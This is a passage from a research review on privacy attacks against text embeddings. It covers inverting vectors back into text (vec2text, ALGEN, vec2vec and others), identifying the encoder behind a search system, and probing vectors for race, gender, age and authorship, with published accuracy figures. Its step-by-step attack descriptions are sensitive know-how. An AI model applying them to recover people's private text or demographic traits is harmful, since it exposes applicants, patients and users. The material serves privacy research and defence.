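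In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Kareem Elaasar and Cristina Lopes trained vec2text attacks against two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and against GTR-base for comparison. They trained the attacks on about 8.8 million web passages and tested them on five categories of text, with 800 texts in each. Each text was 60 to 80 characters long, or about a dozen words.

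They counted a reconstruction as exact if it matched the original after they ignored capital letters and stripped whitespace. The shares of exact matches were as follows:

| Category | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4% | 31.6% | 14.8% |
| General instructions | 24.5% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 19.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
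| Wikipedia passages | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.0% |
| Short code snippets | 9.8% | 7.0% | 6.0% |

The health-related texts were prompts of the kind people type into an AI assistant, not patient records. Elaasar and Lopes found them by searching a public collection of instructions for 15 keywords, such as "disease", "patient" and "therapy". A prompt asking about the symptoms of a disease may not be about the person who wrote it.

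They are also probably easier to recover than clinical notes, because many follow stock patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...". An attacker who works out the pattern and the disease may have the whole sentence. A clinical note contains abbreviations, measurements and details about one patient, which are much harder to guess. The 47.4% is therefore not an estimate for hospital data. Elaasar and Lopes also did not test how many prompts an attacker could reconstruct from stock phrases alone, so it is unclear how much of the success came from the embedding.

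The results for paraphrased instructions support the same conclusion. When a language model changed the words and word order of each general instruction but kept its meaning, exact match fell for all three encoders, possibly because the attack tends to choose the most common phrasing, which works less well when the original is worded unusually.

Reconstructions that failed the exact-match test could still be revealing. One of the original texts was a question about the early warning signs of type 2 diabetes in adults. The attack reconstructed it from OpenAI's embedding as a question about the symptoms of type 2 diabetes and how doctors treat it. The wording and part of the question were wrong, but a reader would still know which disease the writer had asked about. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure how often the attack recovered names, numbers or other sensitive details.

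GTR-base's rates here are far below the 92% from 2023, but the tests were very different. Elaasar and Lopes used at most five rounds of correction and no beam search. Beam search had more than doubled exact match in each of the three main 2023 tests. Their attack was also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, and results from Seputis and colleagues suggest that such a mismatch can hurt recovery. A more thorough attack would probably recover more than the table shows.

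The order of the encoders is less certain. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once and give no margins of error. OpenAI's encoder came first in all five categories, and by a wide margin on health prompts, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the attack may suit that encoder better. The order also matches the length of the vectors (1,536, 1,024 and 768 numbers), but the encoders differ in too many other ways for this to show that longer vectors are riskier. To test that, researchers would have to shorten one encoder's vectors and repeat the attack.

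### Short prose, long documents and rare strings

This evidence strongly suggests that vectors of short prose are not safe to share. An attacker who can query the encoder can recover many single sentences word for word and learn the subject of many others, so these vectors don't hide text the way cryptographic hashes are meant to. A company that stores one vector for each chat message, search query or short form answer has good reason to protect those vectors the way it protects the text, as Morris and colleagues recommend.

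None of these experiments covered texts longer than 128 tokens, and a 400-word cover letter has several times as many. Recovery fell steeply between 32 and 128 tokens, which supports Cursor's argument that longer texts are harder to reverse. This does not show that they are safe, since an attack that gets almost every passage slightly wrong can still recover most of the words. Amina's exposure may also depend on how the agency divides her letter. If it embeds each sentence separately instead of the whole letter at once, each text is well within the tested lengths.

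Rare strings, such as unusual surnames, account numbers and passwords, need separate tests, whatever the length of the text. The attacks recovered 89% of full names from short clinical notes but only 4% of hard passwords, so success with one kind of string doesn't reliably predict success with another. Average scores can hide these differences, because a reconstruction that gets every word right except the surname scores well even though it may identify the wrong person. Recovering only the surname may be enough to identify the patient, despite a low score.

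## Recovering text with little or no access to the encoder

Vec2text trains on millions of texts paired with their vectors and re-embeds every guess, so a thief needs extensive access to the encoder to use it. That requirement does little to make vectors safer than text when the encoder is commercial or open, because thieves can use the encoder too. It offers more protection to a company like ManpowerGroup, which adapted its encoder to its own data, so outsiders cannot simply buy access to the same one.

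Researchers have since removed these requirements, usually by adding others. Huang and colleagues' attack and *ALGEN* don't query the encoder, but they need some leaked pairs of texts and their vectors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) and *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) need no leaked pairs but do query the encoder. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) use neither queries nor pairs, but they need a large collection of stolen vectors.

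| Method | Encoder known? | Queries to the encoder | Leaked pairs | Training for each encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vec2text | Yes | For training and for every guess | None, because the attacker makes millions by querying | Yes |
| Surrogate encoder | No | None | 4,000 to 8,000 in the main tests | Yes |
| ALGEN | No | None | From one upwards, with little gain beyond 2,000 | One calculation |
| ZSinvert | Yes | For every round of guesses | None | No |
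| Zero2Text | Yes | During the attack | None | None beforehand |
| vec2vec | No | None | None, but tens of thousands of vectors or more | Yes, for days |
| mini-vec2vec | No | None | None, but tens of thousands of vectors | Yes, on an ordinary processor |

### Building a stand-in for the hidden encoder

Huang and colleagues imagine a breach at a health chatbot or a job recommendation platform. The thief gets many vectors but only a few thousand of the documents behind them, and does not know which encoder the company used. The attack builds a surrogate encoder, a stand-in that the thief can query freely:

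1. The thief takes any public encoder and adds a small layer that converts its vectors. Training adjusts this layer until the surrogate's vectors for the leaked texts come close to the leaked vectors, and until the similarities between texts match too.
2. The thief embeds a large collection of other text with the surrogate and trains a language model to turn those vectors back into sentences.
3. During training, a classifier tries to tell the surrogate's vectors from the real ones. The surrogate changes until the classifier struggles.
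4. The thief feeds the stolen vectors to the language model.

Huang and colleagues measured success with Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 100 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. With 8,000 leaked pairs, their attack on vectors from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 scored 22 on Wikipedia material, 20 on film reviews and 13 on news. A version of GEIA trained on the same pairs scored 14, 11 and 6. The surrogate clearly helps, but at these scores most of the exact wording is still missing.

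The attacker did not need to guess the right encoder, because for each hidden encoder, changing the public encoder behind the surrogate changed the results by less than two percentage points. The number of leaked text-embedding pairs mattered more. With 2,000 pairs, the attack did about half as well as one trained on the hidden encoder's real vectors, and it needed about 16,000 to match it.

The attack worked much better on clinical notes. Huang and colleagues kept only the first sentence of each note from MIMIC-III and assumed 4,000 leaked pairs. The attack recovered 99% of ages, 99% of sexes and 79% of diseases. GEIA recovered 95% of sexes but only 8% of ages and 19% of diseases.

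These clinical figures may be too high. First sentences of notes follow a formula (age, sex, history, reason for admission), which makes them easier to recover than most text. But in all three published examples, the reconstruction differs from the original only in a few synonyms, such as "past" for "history". Huang and colleagues had enlarged their leaked set by having a language model change a couple of words in each text. The examples look as if near copies of the test notes were among the attack's training texts, although three examples cannot show whether that happened.

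### Aligning two spaces with a thousand pairs

*ALGEN* needs fewer leaked pairs because it separates writing sentences from matching encoders. The attacker first trains a model to turn vectors from their own encoder back into text. This training uses 150,000 public sentences and no data from the victim, and it takes about three hours on one graphics processor.

The attacker then has to convert the stolen vectors into the form this model expects. Each leaked text i has two vectors: vᵢ from the hidden encoder, and aᵢ, which the attacker computes with their own encoder. The attacker looks for the matrix W that minimises

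Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − vᵢW‖²

This is ordinary linear regression, so a formula gives W in one step. Multiplying any other stolen vector by W estimates the vector that the attacker's own encoder would have produced for the hidden text.

With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN reached Rouge-L scores between 38 and 46 on six encoders, including about 41 on two from OpenAI. Random vectors scored 7. Vec2text stayed below 20 on the four open encoders with the same number of pairs. ALGEN scored about 10 with a single pair, barely better than random, and passed 20 with 30 pairs. Its scores rose steeply up to 1,000 pairs and only slightly from 2,000 to 8,000.

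The attacker's text generator probably causes much of the remaining error. Even on vectors from the attacker's own encoder, which need no conversion, it scored only 54. A better generator could therefore improve the attack without more leaked data. The method did worse on web passages from a different collection, scoring between 15 and 22.

*Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* lists ALGEN among methods that repeatedly re-embed their guesses, but ALGEN doesn't do this. Its regression does need the text behind each leaked vector, whether from a leak or from queries.

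A thousand text-vector pairs is a small leak for a recruitment agency, particularly if its database stores text next to some of the vectors. A thief could also create pairs by sending the agency 30 invented applications before the theft, but would then have to work out which stolen vectors came from those applications.

### Searching with queries but no leaked pairs

Zhang and colleagues' method, ZSinvert, uses a general-purpose language model to write a rough text. As the model writes, the attacker embeds many possible continuations and keeps those closest to the stolen vector. The model then paraphrases and corrects the best text over several rounds, each guided by the same comparison. The attacker can use the method on a new encoder immediately, but must query that encoder throughout.

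Zhang and colleagues tested it on emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal messages are now public. They report that 82% to 92% of the emails leaked information. GPT-4 compared each reconstruction with its original and judged whether it leaked any information at all. If an email moved a meeting about a gas contract to Tuesday, a reconstruction that mentioned only a business meeting could count as a leak. The reconstructions matched far fewer of the emails' actual words than the leakage rates might suggest.

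Kim and colleagues argue that earlier attacks either need too many queries or depend on leaked texts of the same kind as the victim's. Zero2Text combines the two approaches. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker embeds them with their own encoder. A linear map like ALGEN's then predicts what the victim's encoder would return, so the attacker can score candidates without querying the victim's encoder for each one. The attacker updates the map during the attack, using text and vector pairs from the queries. The attack needs no leak, but a company would still block it by keeping outsiders from querying its encoder.

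### How vec2vec matches two spaces without pairs

Jha and colleagues assume a much weaker attacker, who has a collection of vectors from an unknown encoder and cannot query it. The attacker knows only that the vectors came from text and what language the text was in, but can use a different, public encoder.

Vectors from two encoders usually cannot be compared directly, but the similarities within each set may be nearly the same. Take the three made-up vectors from earlier, and suppose a second encoder produces the same numbers in a different order:

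| Sentence | Hidden encoder | Public encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Amina, hospital nurse | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| Grace, clinic nurse | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| Piotr, lorry driver | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0, 0.6) |

Amina's two vectors have a similarity of only 0.48. But in both columns, the similarity is 0.96 between Amina and Grace, 0.48 between Grace and Piotr, and 0.36 between Amina and Piotr. Someone who had both columns in random order and without names could use these three numbers to match every vector with its partner.

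Jha and colleagues assume that this works on a large scale. They build on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the conjecture that large neural networks trained on different data come to represent the world in similar ways. They propose a stronger version, that text encoders share enough structure for someone to learn to translate between their embeddings without matched examples.

The real task is also harder than the example because the two collections contain different texts, so no vector has an exact partner. Vec2vec therefore trains networks to translate the whole collection. One network, F₁, translates hidden vectors into public ones, and another, F₂, does the reverse. Both translations pass through a shared intermediate space. Training optimizes the networks for several goals at once.

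Translated vectors should look like real vectors from the other encoder, so a classifier tries to tell them apart, as in the surrogate attack. But a translator could pass this test while turning every nurse into a driver and every driver into a nurse. A round trip to the other encoder's space and back should also return nearly the same vector, so that F₂(F₁(x)) is close to x, but a consistent swap would pass this test too. Vec2vec therefore also requires translation to preserve the similarities between texts, which can rule out such a swap. A simpler requirement is that a vector stay nearly the same when mapped into the shared space and back to its own encoder's space. In a test on one pair of encoders, accuracy fell from 91% to zero when Jha and colleagues removed either the round-trip rule or the similarity rule.

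In most experiments, the researchers trained the translator on a million 64-token Wikipedia passages for each encoder, with no passage in both sets. They then translated vectors of new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 real vectors came from the same text. Between encoders built on different underlying models, translated vectors matched 82% to 100% of the time, and untranslated vectors matched 0% of the time. When the encoders shared an underlying model, untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time, so a secret encoder closely related to a public one may have little protection.

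### What vec2vec extracted from posts, records and emails

Accurate translation would let a thief use tools made for the public encoder. Jha and colleagues first tried to infer topics and diseases from the translated vector. They embedded the name of each topic or disease with the public encoder and found which names were closest to that vector. This method requires no labelled examples.

Choosing the closest of 19 topics to a Twitter post's translated vector gave the correct topic 24% to 38% of the time. The same method was correct 24% to 34% of the time with each encoder's own vectors, so translation lost little accuracy, but the method was weak even without translation.

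For each patient record from MIMIC, the thief chose the ten closest of 2,673 disease descriptions and succeeded if at least one applied to the patient. Between encoders built on different models, the thief succeeded 9% to 36% of the time, compared with 3% to 20% without translation and 76% to 100% with the right encoder's vectors, so translation lost most of the medical detail. For all six pairs of related encoders, translation gave worse results than the raw vectors, which succeeded 40% to 98% of the time. A thief who suspects that the hidden encoder is related to a public one might therefore do better without translation.

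Jha and colleagues also ran ZSinvert on translated vectors of 50 Enron emails and 50 tweets. To measure leakage, they had GPT-4o answer yes or no to the question "Does the reconstructed email leak any information about the original email?" For the best pairs of encoders, it answered yes for 80% of the emails (40 of 50) and 67% of the tweets. To interpret the 80%, one would also need to know how often GPT-4o answers yes when it compares an email with the reconstruction of a different one.

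The published examples are garbled but revealing. An email saying that an expense report was ready for approval was reconstructed as a text about an "upcoming expense statement". A message to someone called John about trades was reconstructed as one about future transactions, with the name "John G". The G did not appear in the part of the original email that Jha and colleagues printed.

### How realistic are attacks on vectors alone?

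The attack was unreliable at first. Jha and colleagues trained 15 translators between two encoders built on different models, and only three reached 80% accuracy within the time allowed. Most full training runs took one to seven days on a graphics processor. A thief would also struggle to tell which run had worked, because measuring accuracy requires matched vectors.

Dar addressed both the resource demands and the instability with mini-vec2vec, which replaces the networks with a linear map that is close to a rotation. It sorts each collection into clusters, assuming that common subjects form clusters in both, and matches the clusters by their similarities to one another, much as the three numbers above identified Amina, Grace and Piotr. After a first rotation lines up the two sets, the method improves it by repeatedly matching each rotated vector to its nearest neighbours and refitting.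 Dar reports that mini-vec2vec matches or exceeds vec2vec's alignment, runs on an ordinary processor and needs 60,000 samples instead of two million.

Vec2vec can also work with less stolen data than its main experiments used. With a million public vectors, the right text ranked first 92% of the time when the method also had a million vectors from the hidden encoder, 81% with 50,000, and only 1% with 10,000. A thief who stole the vectors of a small agency's applicants would probably have too few for the method to work.

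A more serious limitation is that both sets of training texts came from the same source. Dar explicitly assumes that the texts differ but come from one underlying distribution. Vec2vec's translators for clinical records were also trained on Wikipedia-based text embedded by both encoders. A thief who had only a hospital's vectors would have no Wikipedia vectors from the hidden encoder, and would have to match the hospital's notes against whatever medical text was publicly available. That might work, since the thief could collect similar notes, but these experiments did not test it. They did show that matching got worse when the subject changed. Between encoders built on different models, the right clinical record came first in only 1% to 60% of cases.

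### Finding out which encoder a search system uses

Many deployers use a common encoder but don't disclose which one. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) shows how an outsider can identify the encoder behind a search system from a list of candidates. The attack doesn't use stolen vectors or recover any text.

The attacker can send queries to the system and see which documents it returns, but not their order or similarity scores. The attacker also has the full document collection and a list of candidate encoders that includes the right one. They build a copy of the search system with each candidate, send every copy the same queries as the real system, and rule out any candidate whose copy returns different documents.

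Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 open encoders on 7,433 questions that a language model had written. When the retrieval system returned three documents, 1,249 of the questions could tell the encoders apart, and when it returned five, 4,547 could. Attackers usually needed only a few randomly chosen questions. Strings of random letters also worked, even on a chatbot that refused to answer them, because the system behind it still retrieved documents.

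A deployer can defend itself by hiding the retrieved documents or by returning only those that are very similar to the query. The similarity limit made search much worse for some encoders. Raelijohn and colleagues did not test commercial encoders such as those from OpenAI and Google.

This threatens public services more than private databases. An outsider does not have the agency's collection of résumés, so cannot rebuild its search. But a medical search engine may run on published articles while its users type in their own symptoms. An attacker who identified the encoder and then obtained the vectors of those queries could use vec2text or ZSinvert to try to recover what the users typed.

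### The gist and the exact words

The attacks with less access recover fewer details. *ALGEN* turned an advert for flights from Hermosillo, in Mexico, into an almost identical one for flights from "Las Vegas (Mexico)". The F1 score for matching names, dates and numbers between originals and reconstructions was only 20% to 24%, with 28% to 34% for organisations and 11% to 15% for dates. Some sentences came back almost word for word, but these included the kind of standard notice that many websites share.

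Alignment errors help explain this. ALGEN's converted vectors had similarities of 0.89 to 0.95 with the vectors they were meant to match, and vec2vec's translations of Wikipedia text reached 0.74 to 0.92. For the German painter, vec2text's guess still had the wrong day and town at a similarity of 0.99. These figures come from different encoders and are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a small error in a vector can replace one person's details with another's in the recovered text without changing its subject. An attacker who has only vectors cannot check whether "John G" is right.

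A thousand pairs can be enough to recover much of a short text, and an attacker who can query the encoder needs no leaked pairs. The claim that inversion needs millions of pairs and unlimited queries is therefore out of date. Evidence still suggests that keeping the encoder private makes exact recovery harder. In experiments where attackers had only vectors from an unrelated encoder, they recovered mostly topics and fragments.

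Revealing only a text's topic can still cause harm. If a vector reveals only a disease but the database stores a patient's name beside it, a thief can link the disease to the patient. A thief who stole the database from Amina's agency might learn from a vector only that an applicant is a children's nurse, but the postcode and certifications in the same database could narrow the search to a few people.

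## Inferring personal attributes without recovering the text

Attribute inference predicts a fact about a person, such as age group or nationality, directly from a vector. It can succeed where inversion fails, because a long letter's vector may lose most of the wording but keep enough information to distinguish older applicants from younger ones.

### How a probe works

Suppose a contractor receives the vectors of 1,000 applicants from Amina's agency, without their letters, and wants to know who is over 50. The contractor already knows the ages of 400 of them from public profiles, which is enough to train a probe:

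1. The contractor pairs each of the 400 vectors with the known answer.
2. They set aside 100 of these pairs for a test. If a person has several texts in the collection, all of them go on the same side, so the probe cannot score by recognising someone it has already seen.
3. They train a small classifier on the other 300 pairs. The encoder and the vectors stay as they are.
4. They run the classifier on the 100 test vectors and count the right answers.
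5. They compare the result with what guessing would achieve.

The usual classifier is logistic regression. It gives each position in the vector a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · e + b)))

Here e is the vector, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. With made-up weights of (2, −1, 3) and a constant of −0.5, Amina's vector (0.8, 0.6, 0) gives a sum of 0.5 and a 62% probability that she is over 50. This is a linear probe, which can only add up the evidence from each position in the vector. A small neural network can also use combinations of positions, such as two whose values matter only when both are high.

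The accuracy a probe can reach by guessing depends on the mix of people in the data. About 72% of the hospital records that Liu and colleagues used belong to patients whom the hospital registered as White, so a probe that ignored the vectors and always predicted "White" would be right about 72% of the time. Researchers therefore often test on equal numbers from each group, so that guessing is right 50% of the time with two groups and 20% with five.

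A powerful probe can also score well by memorising its training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose training the same probe on a control task with random labels, which it can learn only by memorising. They call the gap between the real score and the control score selectivity. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reports that linear probes tend to have high selectivity and neural probes low selectivity. Selectivity matters most to researchers who want to know how a model represents language. For privacy, the main question is whether the probe works on people outside its training data. If it does, the embedding reveals the attribute, even if the probe's selectivity is low.

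Failing to find an attribute with a probe is weaker evidence than finding one. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus that when a linear probe finds nothing, it shows only that no linear pattern was detectable in that particular vector. Another classifier might still find the attribute.

### Matching a vector with candidate answers

An attacker who can use the encoder may not need any labelled examples. In *Understanding Privacy Risks of Embeddings Induced by Large Language Models*, Zhu, Shao and colleagues (2024) embedded each possible answer and chose the one whose vector was closest to the stolen vector. If "nurse" has the made-up vector (0.71, 0.71, 0) and "driver" has (0, 0.28, 0.96), their similarities to Amina's sentence are 0.99 and 0.17, so the attacker chooses "nurse". Jha and colleagues later applied the same method to disease names.

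Zhu and colleagues chose this method because training a classifier for each of the many sensitive attributes would be impractical with so few labels. But matching relies on the encoder placing a text near the name of the attribute, which is likely when the text discusses that attribute. A cover letter from a 55-year-old, however, won't necessarily be placed near the phrase "over 50". A probe can still infer age in that case because it learns from examples which patterns go with age.

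### Stated, implied and correlated attributes

"Amina nurses children on a hospital ward" states her occupation. An encoder that lost this information would be useless for matching her with jobs.

Other texts only imply a fact. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes an online post by someone who bought hair clippers for about 100 Swiss francs and was glad to avoid Zürich barbershop prices. The post also mentions Swiss living, but most readers would already have inferred where the writer lives from the currency and the city.

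Sometimes a model can infer an attribute only from a statistical link between a group and a style or topic. In an example from the same paper, a language model was given a post about the writer's fondness for old films and guessed that the writer was a woman, partly because of a "relatable and expressive tone". Nothing in the post implies this, and the same reasoning would misclassify many men as women.

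In both examples a model read the text itself, but the distinction also applies to embeddings. If a probe can predict an occupation that the text names, this confirms that the embedding kept the text's meaning. But when a probe can predict race from the embeddings of notes that never mention it, a deployer cannot solve the problem by deleting a few words, and may not know that it exists.

### Race, gender and age in tweets

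An early test used attributes that most of the texts did not state. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained small encoders on tasks with no inherent link to demographics. One task was to predict whether a tweet had originally mentioned another user from its text with any mentions removed. They then trained neural probes to predict the attributes from the vectors. They also tested DeepMoji, a public encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji. Guessing would score 50% in every test.

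| Attribute | Classifier trained directly on the tweets | Probe on the mention encoder | Probe on DeepMoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race (Black or White) | 83.9% | 71.5% | 84.7% |
| Gender | 67.7% | 60.1% | 67.2% |
| Age (18–34 or 35 and over) | 64.8% | 59.4% | 67.1% |

The probes on DeepMoji vectors did about as well as classifiers given the tweet text, so the vectors kept nearly all the demographic signal that such classifiers could detect.

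The race figures need caution because the users did not report their own race. Earlier researchers had estimated it from each user's location and words, and Elazar and Goldberg used African-American English and Standard American English as stand-ins for Black and White writers. They describe this as an extreme case in which language strongly predicts the label. For gender and age, annotators checked the LinkedIn profiles of 436 users, and the signal was much weaker. A probe that is right two times in three is unreliable for any one person, though it could still skew a list of thousands of people.

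Elazar and Goldberg also trained encoders on skewed data, in which one group had written most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. The probe's accuracy at predicting race rose from 64.5% to 73.5%, even though the probe's examples were balanced. A company that adapts an encoder to past hiring outcomes could see the same effect if those outcomes favoured one group.

### Who wrote a sentence

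Identifying an author is harder because there are hundreds of possible answers. Song and Raghunathan gave an attacker 10 to 50 labelled sentences from each of 100 to 800 book authors. A linear classifier then attributed new sentences, and it succeeded if the right author was among its top five guesses. With 100 authors, random guessing would succeed 5% of the time.

The attack worked best on encoders that the researchers had trained contrastively, pulling each sentence's vector towards that of a neighbouring sentence. Neighbouring sentences usually share an author, so this training also pulls one author's sentences together. The encoder had learned from 40 million sentences, which is why the attacker needed so few. The attack was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods, including a classifier trained on the sentences themselves.

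Song and Raghunathan describe an attacker who collects a few public comments by known people and uses them to identify who wrote anonymous text. Amina's agency could do something similar if it embedded signed cover letters and anonymous complaints with the same encoder. But the attack was tested on sentences from books, and sentences from the same book share characters and places, so some of its success may have come from the story rather than the author's style.

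### What the 94% for nationality and occupation refers to

In the best-known result from Zhu and colleagues, an attacker inferred nationality and occupation with 94% accuracy. The texts were short sentences from Wikipedia biographies, which typically open by calling someone, for example, a French painter. Because the attribute was usually in the text, the result is mainly evidence that embeddings preserve stated facts.

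This attacker also recovered text. Zhu and colleagues were concerned that a provider might refuse to embed answers of only one or two words, so their attacker used GPT-2 to turn the vector into a rough text and a second encoder to compare that text with the candidate answers. Direct matching, with full access to the original encoder, did slightly better on nationality and occupation, slightly worse on birth dates, and much better on criminal charges and blood pressure. The table gives the best result for each method.

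| Texts (average length) | Attribute | Through a rough reconstruction | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies (22 words) | Nationality | 94% | 95% |
| | Occupation | 94% | 95% |
| | Birth date | 76% | 74% |
| US criminal cases (181 words) | Criminal charge | 53% | 72% |
| Emergency triage notes (54 words) | What happened to the patient next | 52% | 54% |
| | Blood pressure | 25% | 43% |

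The results for medical notes are far weaker than those for biographies. The outcome after triage often depends on events the note doesn't describe, and blood pressure is an exact number, which embeddings tend to preserve poorly. The 94% is therefore weak evidence about health databases. The 72% for criminal charges is more worrying, because those texts were long and the attacker needed no labelled cases.

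### Race and gender in vectors of hospital notes

Liu and colleagues tested a signal that is harder to see in the text, the patient's race as the hospital had recorded it. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, to summarise doctors' discharge notes, then tried to predict each patient's race from the model's internal vectors. The model did not receive the race field, though a note could still mention race. The five groups were White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and Other, which are administrative categories that can be incomplete or wrong.

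They trained the probes on 20,000 notes and tested them on 2,500 from other patients, with equal numbers from each group, so guessing would score 0.20. They compared two vectors that a hospital might store. One is the vector of the prompt's last token, just before the model starts writing. The other is the average of the vectors of all the prompt's tokens. The linear probe scored about 0.23 on the last-token vector and about 0.32 on the average.

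A score of 0.32 is well above chance, but the probe was wrong about two patients in three. An analyst could use it to make a list with more patients from one group than a random selection would contain, but not to establish any one patient's race.

Most of this signal was probably in ordinary medical wording. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.328 on summaries written by doctors, about the same as the probe on the averaged vector. It scored 0.335 on summaries by the unmodified model, fewer than 1% of which named a racial group. Liu and colleagues suggest that the clues lie in patients' other illnesses, social histories, medicines and patterns of care. Deleting every mention of race from such summaries could still leave these clues in place.

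Gender was much easier to predict. The linear probe scored 0.997 on the averaged vector and 0.769 on the last-token vector, where chance for two groups is 0.50. Clinical notes constantly use "he" and "she", and the dataset includes only notes with a section for the patient's sex, so the near-perfect score probably reflects information stated in the text.

### How SurfaceLoRA cleaned one vector and not the other

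Liu and colleagues then tried to remove race from the last-token vector with a training method they call SurfaceLoRA. It builds on LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. Each training step combines two goals:

1. The model practises writing summaries, and training measures how far its predictions are from the doctors' text.
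2. A linear classifier tries to predict race from the last-token vectors of a separate batch with equal numbers from each group.
3. The classifier adjusts to predict race better. The adapters adjust to write better summaries and to make the classifier's task harder.

In symbols, the adapters minimise

L(summary) − λ · L(race)

where L(race) is the classifier's error and λ sets how much weight the adapters give to increasing it. The classifier minimises L(race), so the two pull in opposite directions.

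Elazar and Goldberg had found that a newly trained classifier could recover attributes even after the classifier used in training had fallen to chance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained new probes on the finished vectors to check whether race could still be recovered. At the best stopping point, with λ at 0.02, the linear probe scored 0.203 and the neural probe 0.206, and the margins of error for both included 0.20. The summaries scored nearly as well as those from ordinary training on a standard measure of overlap with the doctors' text.

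| Linear probe | Last-token vector | Averaged vector |
|---|---|---|
| Race, before (chance 0.20) | about 0.23 | about 0.32 |
| Race, after | 0.203 | about 0.32 |
| Gender, without the method (chance 0.50) | 0.769 | 0.997 |
| Gender, with the method | 0.702 | 0.995 |

The linear probe's results on the averaged vector barely changed. Liu and colleagues suggest that the averaged vector collects weak clues from many tokens, and that a small adjustment aimed at one vector cannot remove them. When they aimed the method at the averaged vector instead and used a stronger classifier during training, the lowest score in their validation tests was still 0.308.

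The success on the last-token vector was also fragile. The original signal was weak, only about three percentage points above chance. The neural probe's score rose from 0.206 to 0.228 when training continued from step 1,200 to step 2,000. A higher λ made the summaries much worse without reliably hiding race. The method also reached chance on the last-token vector of a second language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, so the result is not limited to Llama. Still, a hospital would have to test every version of the model it planned to use.

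### From a model's internal states to embedding APIs

These vectors are internal states of a language model, and customers of an embedding API do not receive them. API vectors come from encoders trained to give related texts similar vectors, and that training could strengthen or weaken the signal for race. The scores of 0.23 and 0.32 are therefore not estimates for OpenAI's or Google's encoders.

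The averaged vector is more similar to a text embedding. EmbeddingGemma also averages its token vectors, then processes the average further. Liu and colleagues note that companies that reuse a language model to produce embeddings commonly average its internal states. TILE, which turns the text columns of a table into features, averages states from a middle layer. The audit is direct evidence of a risk in such systems, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

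Liu and colleagues' advice to test the exact vector that leaves the system also applies to APIs, because a deployer may split a document before embedding it, shorten the vector that the API returns, or average it with others. Shortening is a simpler case than the one they studied. Anyone who has the full vector can calculate the short one, so any attribute that a probe can find in the short vector is also, in principle, available from the full one. A clean result for the full vector would therefore be reassuring about the short one if the probes were strong enough, but a clean result for the short vector would not be reassuring about the full one. The last-token and averaged vectors generally can't be calculated from each other, so a test of one gives no guarantee about the other.

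### Does the probe only detect the topic?

A probe that predicts gender from job applications may simply be detecting applications for nursing jobs, which more women submit. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) makes the general point that a successful probe shows that a vector contains something correlated with the attribute, but not what that something is.

This only partly protects privacy, because an analyst who infers a patient's race from a pattern of illnesses has still learned it. But it does limit the harm that the vector adds. If the agency's database already lists each applicant's job title, and a probe for gender does no better than a guess based on that title, the vector adds no information about gender. Such a probe would also misclassify most male nurses, since it would predict that nurses are women.

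Research on authorship has most closely examined whether vectors also carry personal style. Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, point out that each person tends to write about the same subjects, so a model that recognises authors may really be recognising topics. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, reports how large this effect was in the 2022 paper's test on Reddit posts. The test used AUC, the probability that a model scores a random same-author pair above a random different-author pair, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained without topic control scored 0.79 when the different-author pairs came from anywhere in the data, but only 0.58 when they came from the same conversation.

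Topic sometimes explains much less. The survey also describes an experiment in which 22 measures of style that were useless for telling topics apart still identified authors 93% of the time, compared with 96% for the full set of measures. Text clearly carries a signal for style, so the remaining question is how much of it general-purpose encoders keep.

Text embeddings keep some information about writing style, even when the topic stays the same. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) tested twelve encoders, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Mistral and Voyage. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells one story about a bus journey in many styles, and Félix Fénéon's very short news items, which cover many subjects in one style. GPT-4o rewrote each set to vary or remove the differences in style. According to the survey, the vectors for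 texts on one topic were more spread out when the styles varied, but changes of topic moved the vectors further in most of the encoders. Queneau's styles are deliberately extreme, so ordinary differences in style between applicants would probably have a smaller effect.

*STEB*, a benchmark for style (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), also found that encoders trained for meaning recognise style poorly. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a leading general-purpose encoder, scored 34.7 overall, below a simple count of function words such as "the" (36.5) and far below the best encoder built for style (50.8). Linear probes on three general-purpose encoders still predicted linguistic features with 43% to 49% accuracy, compared with about 20% for guessing among each feature's five equally common levels. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025) similarly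 found that ordinary embeddings could sort books on the same subject by author only weakly or moderately well.

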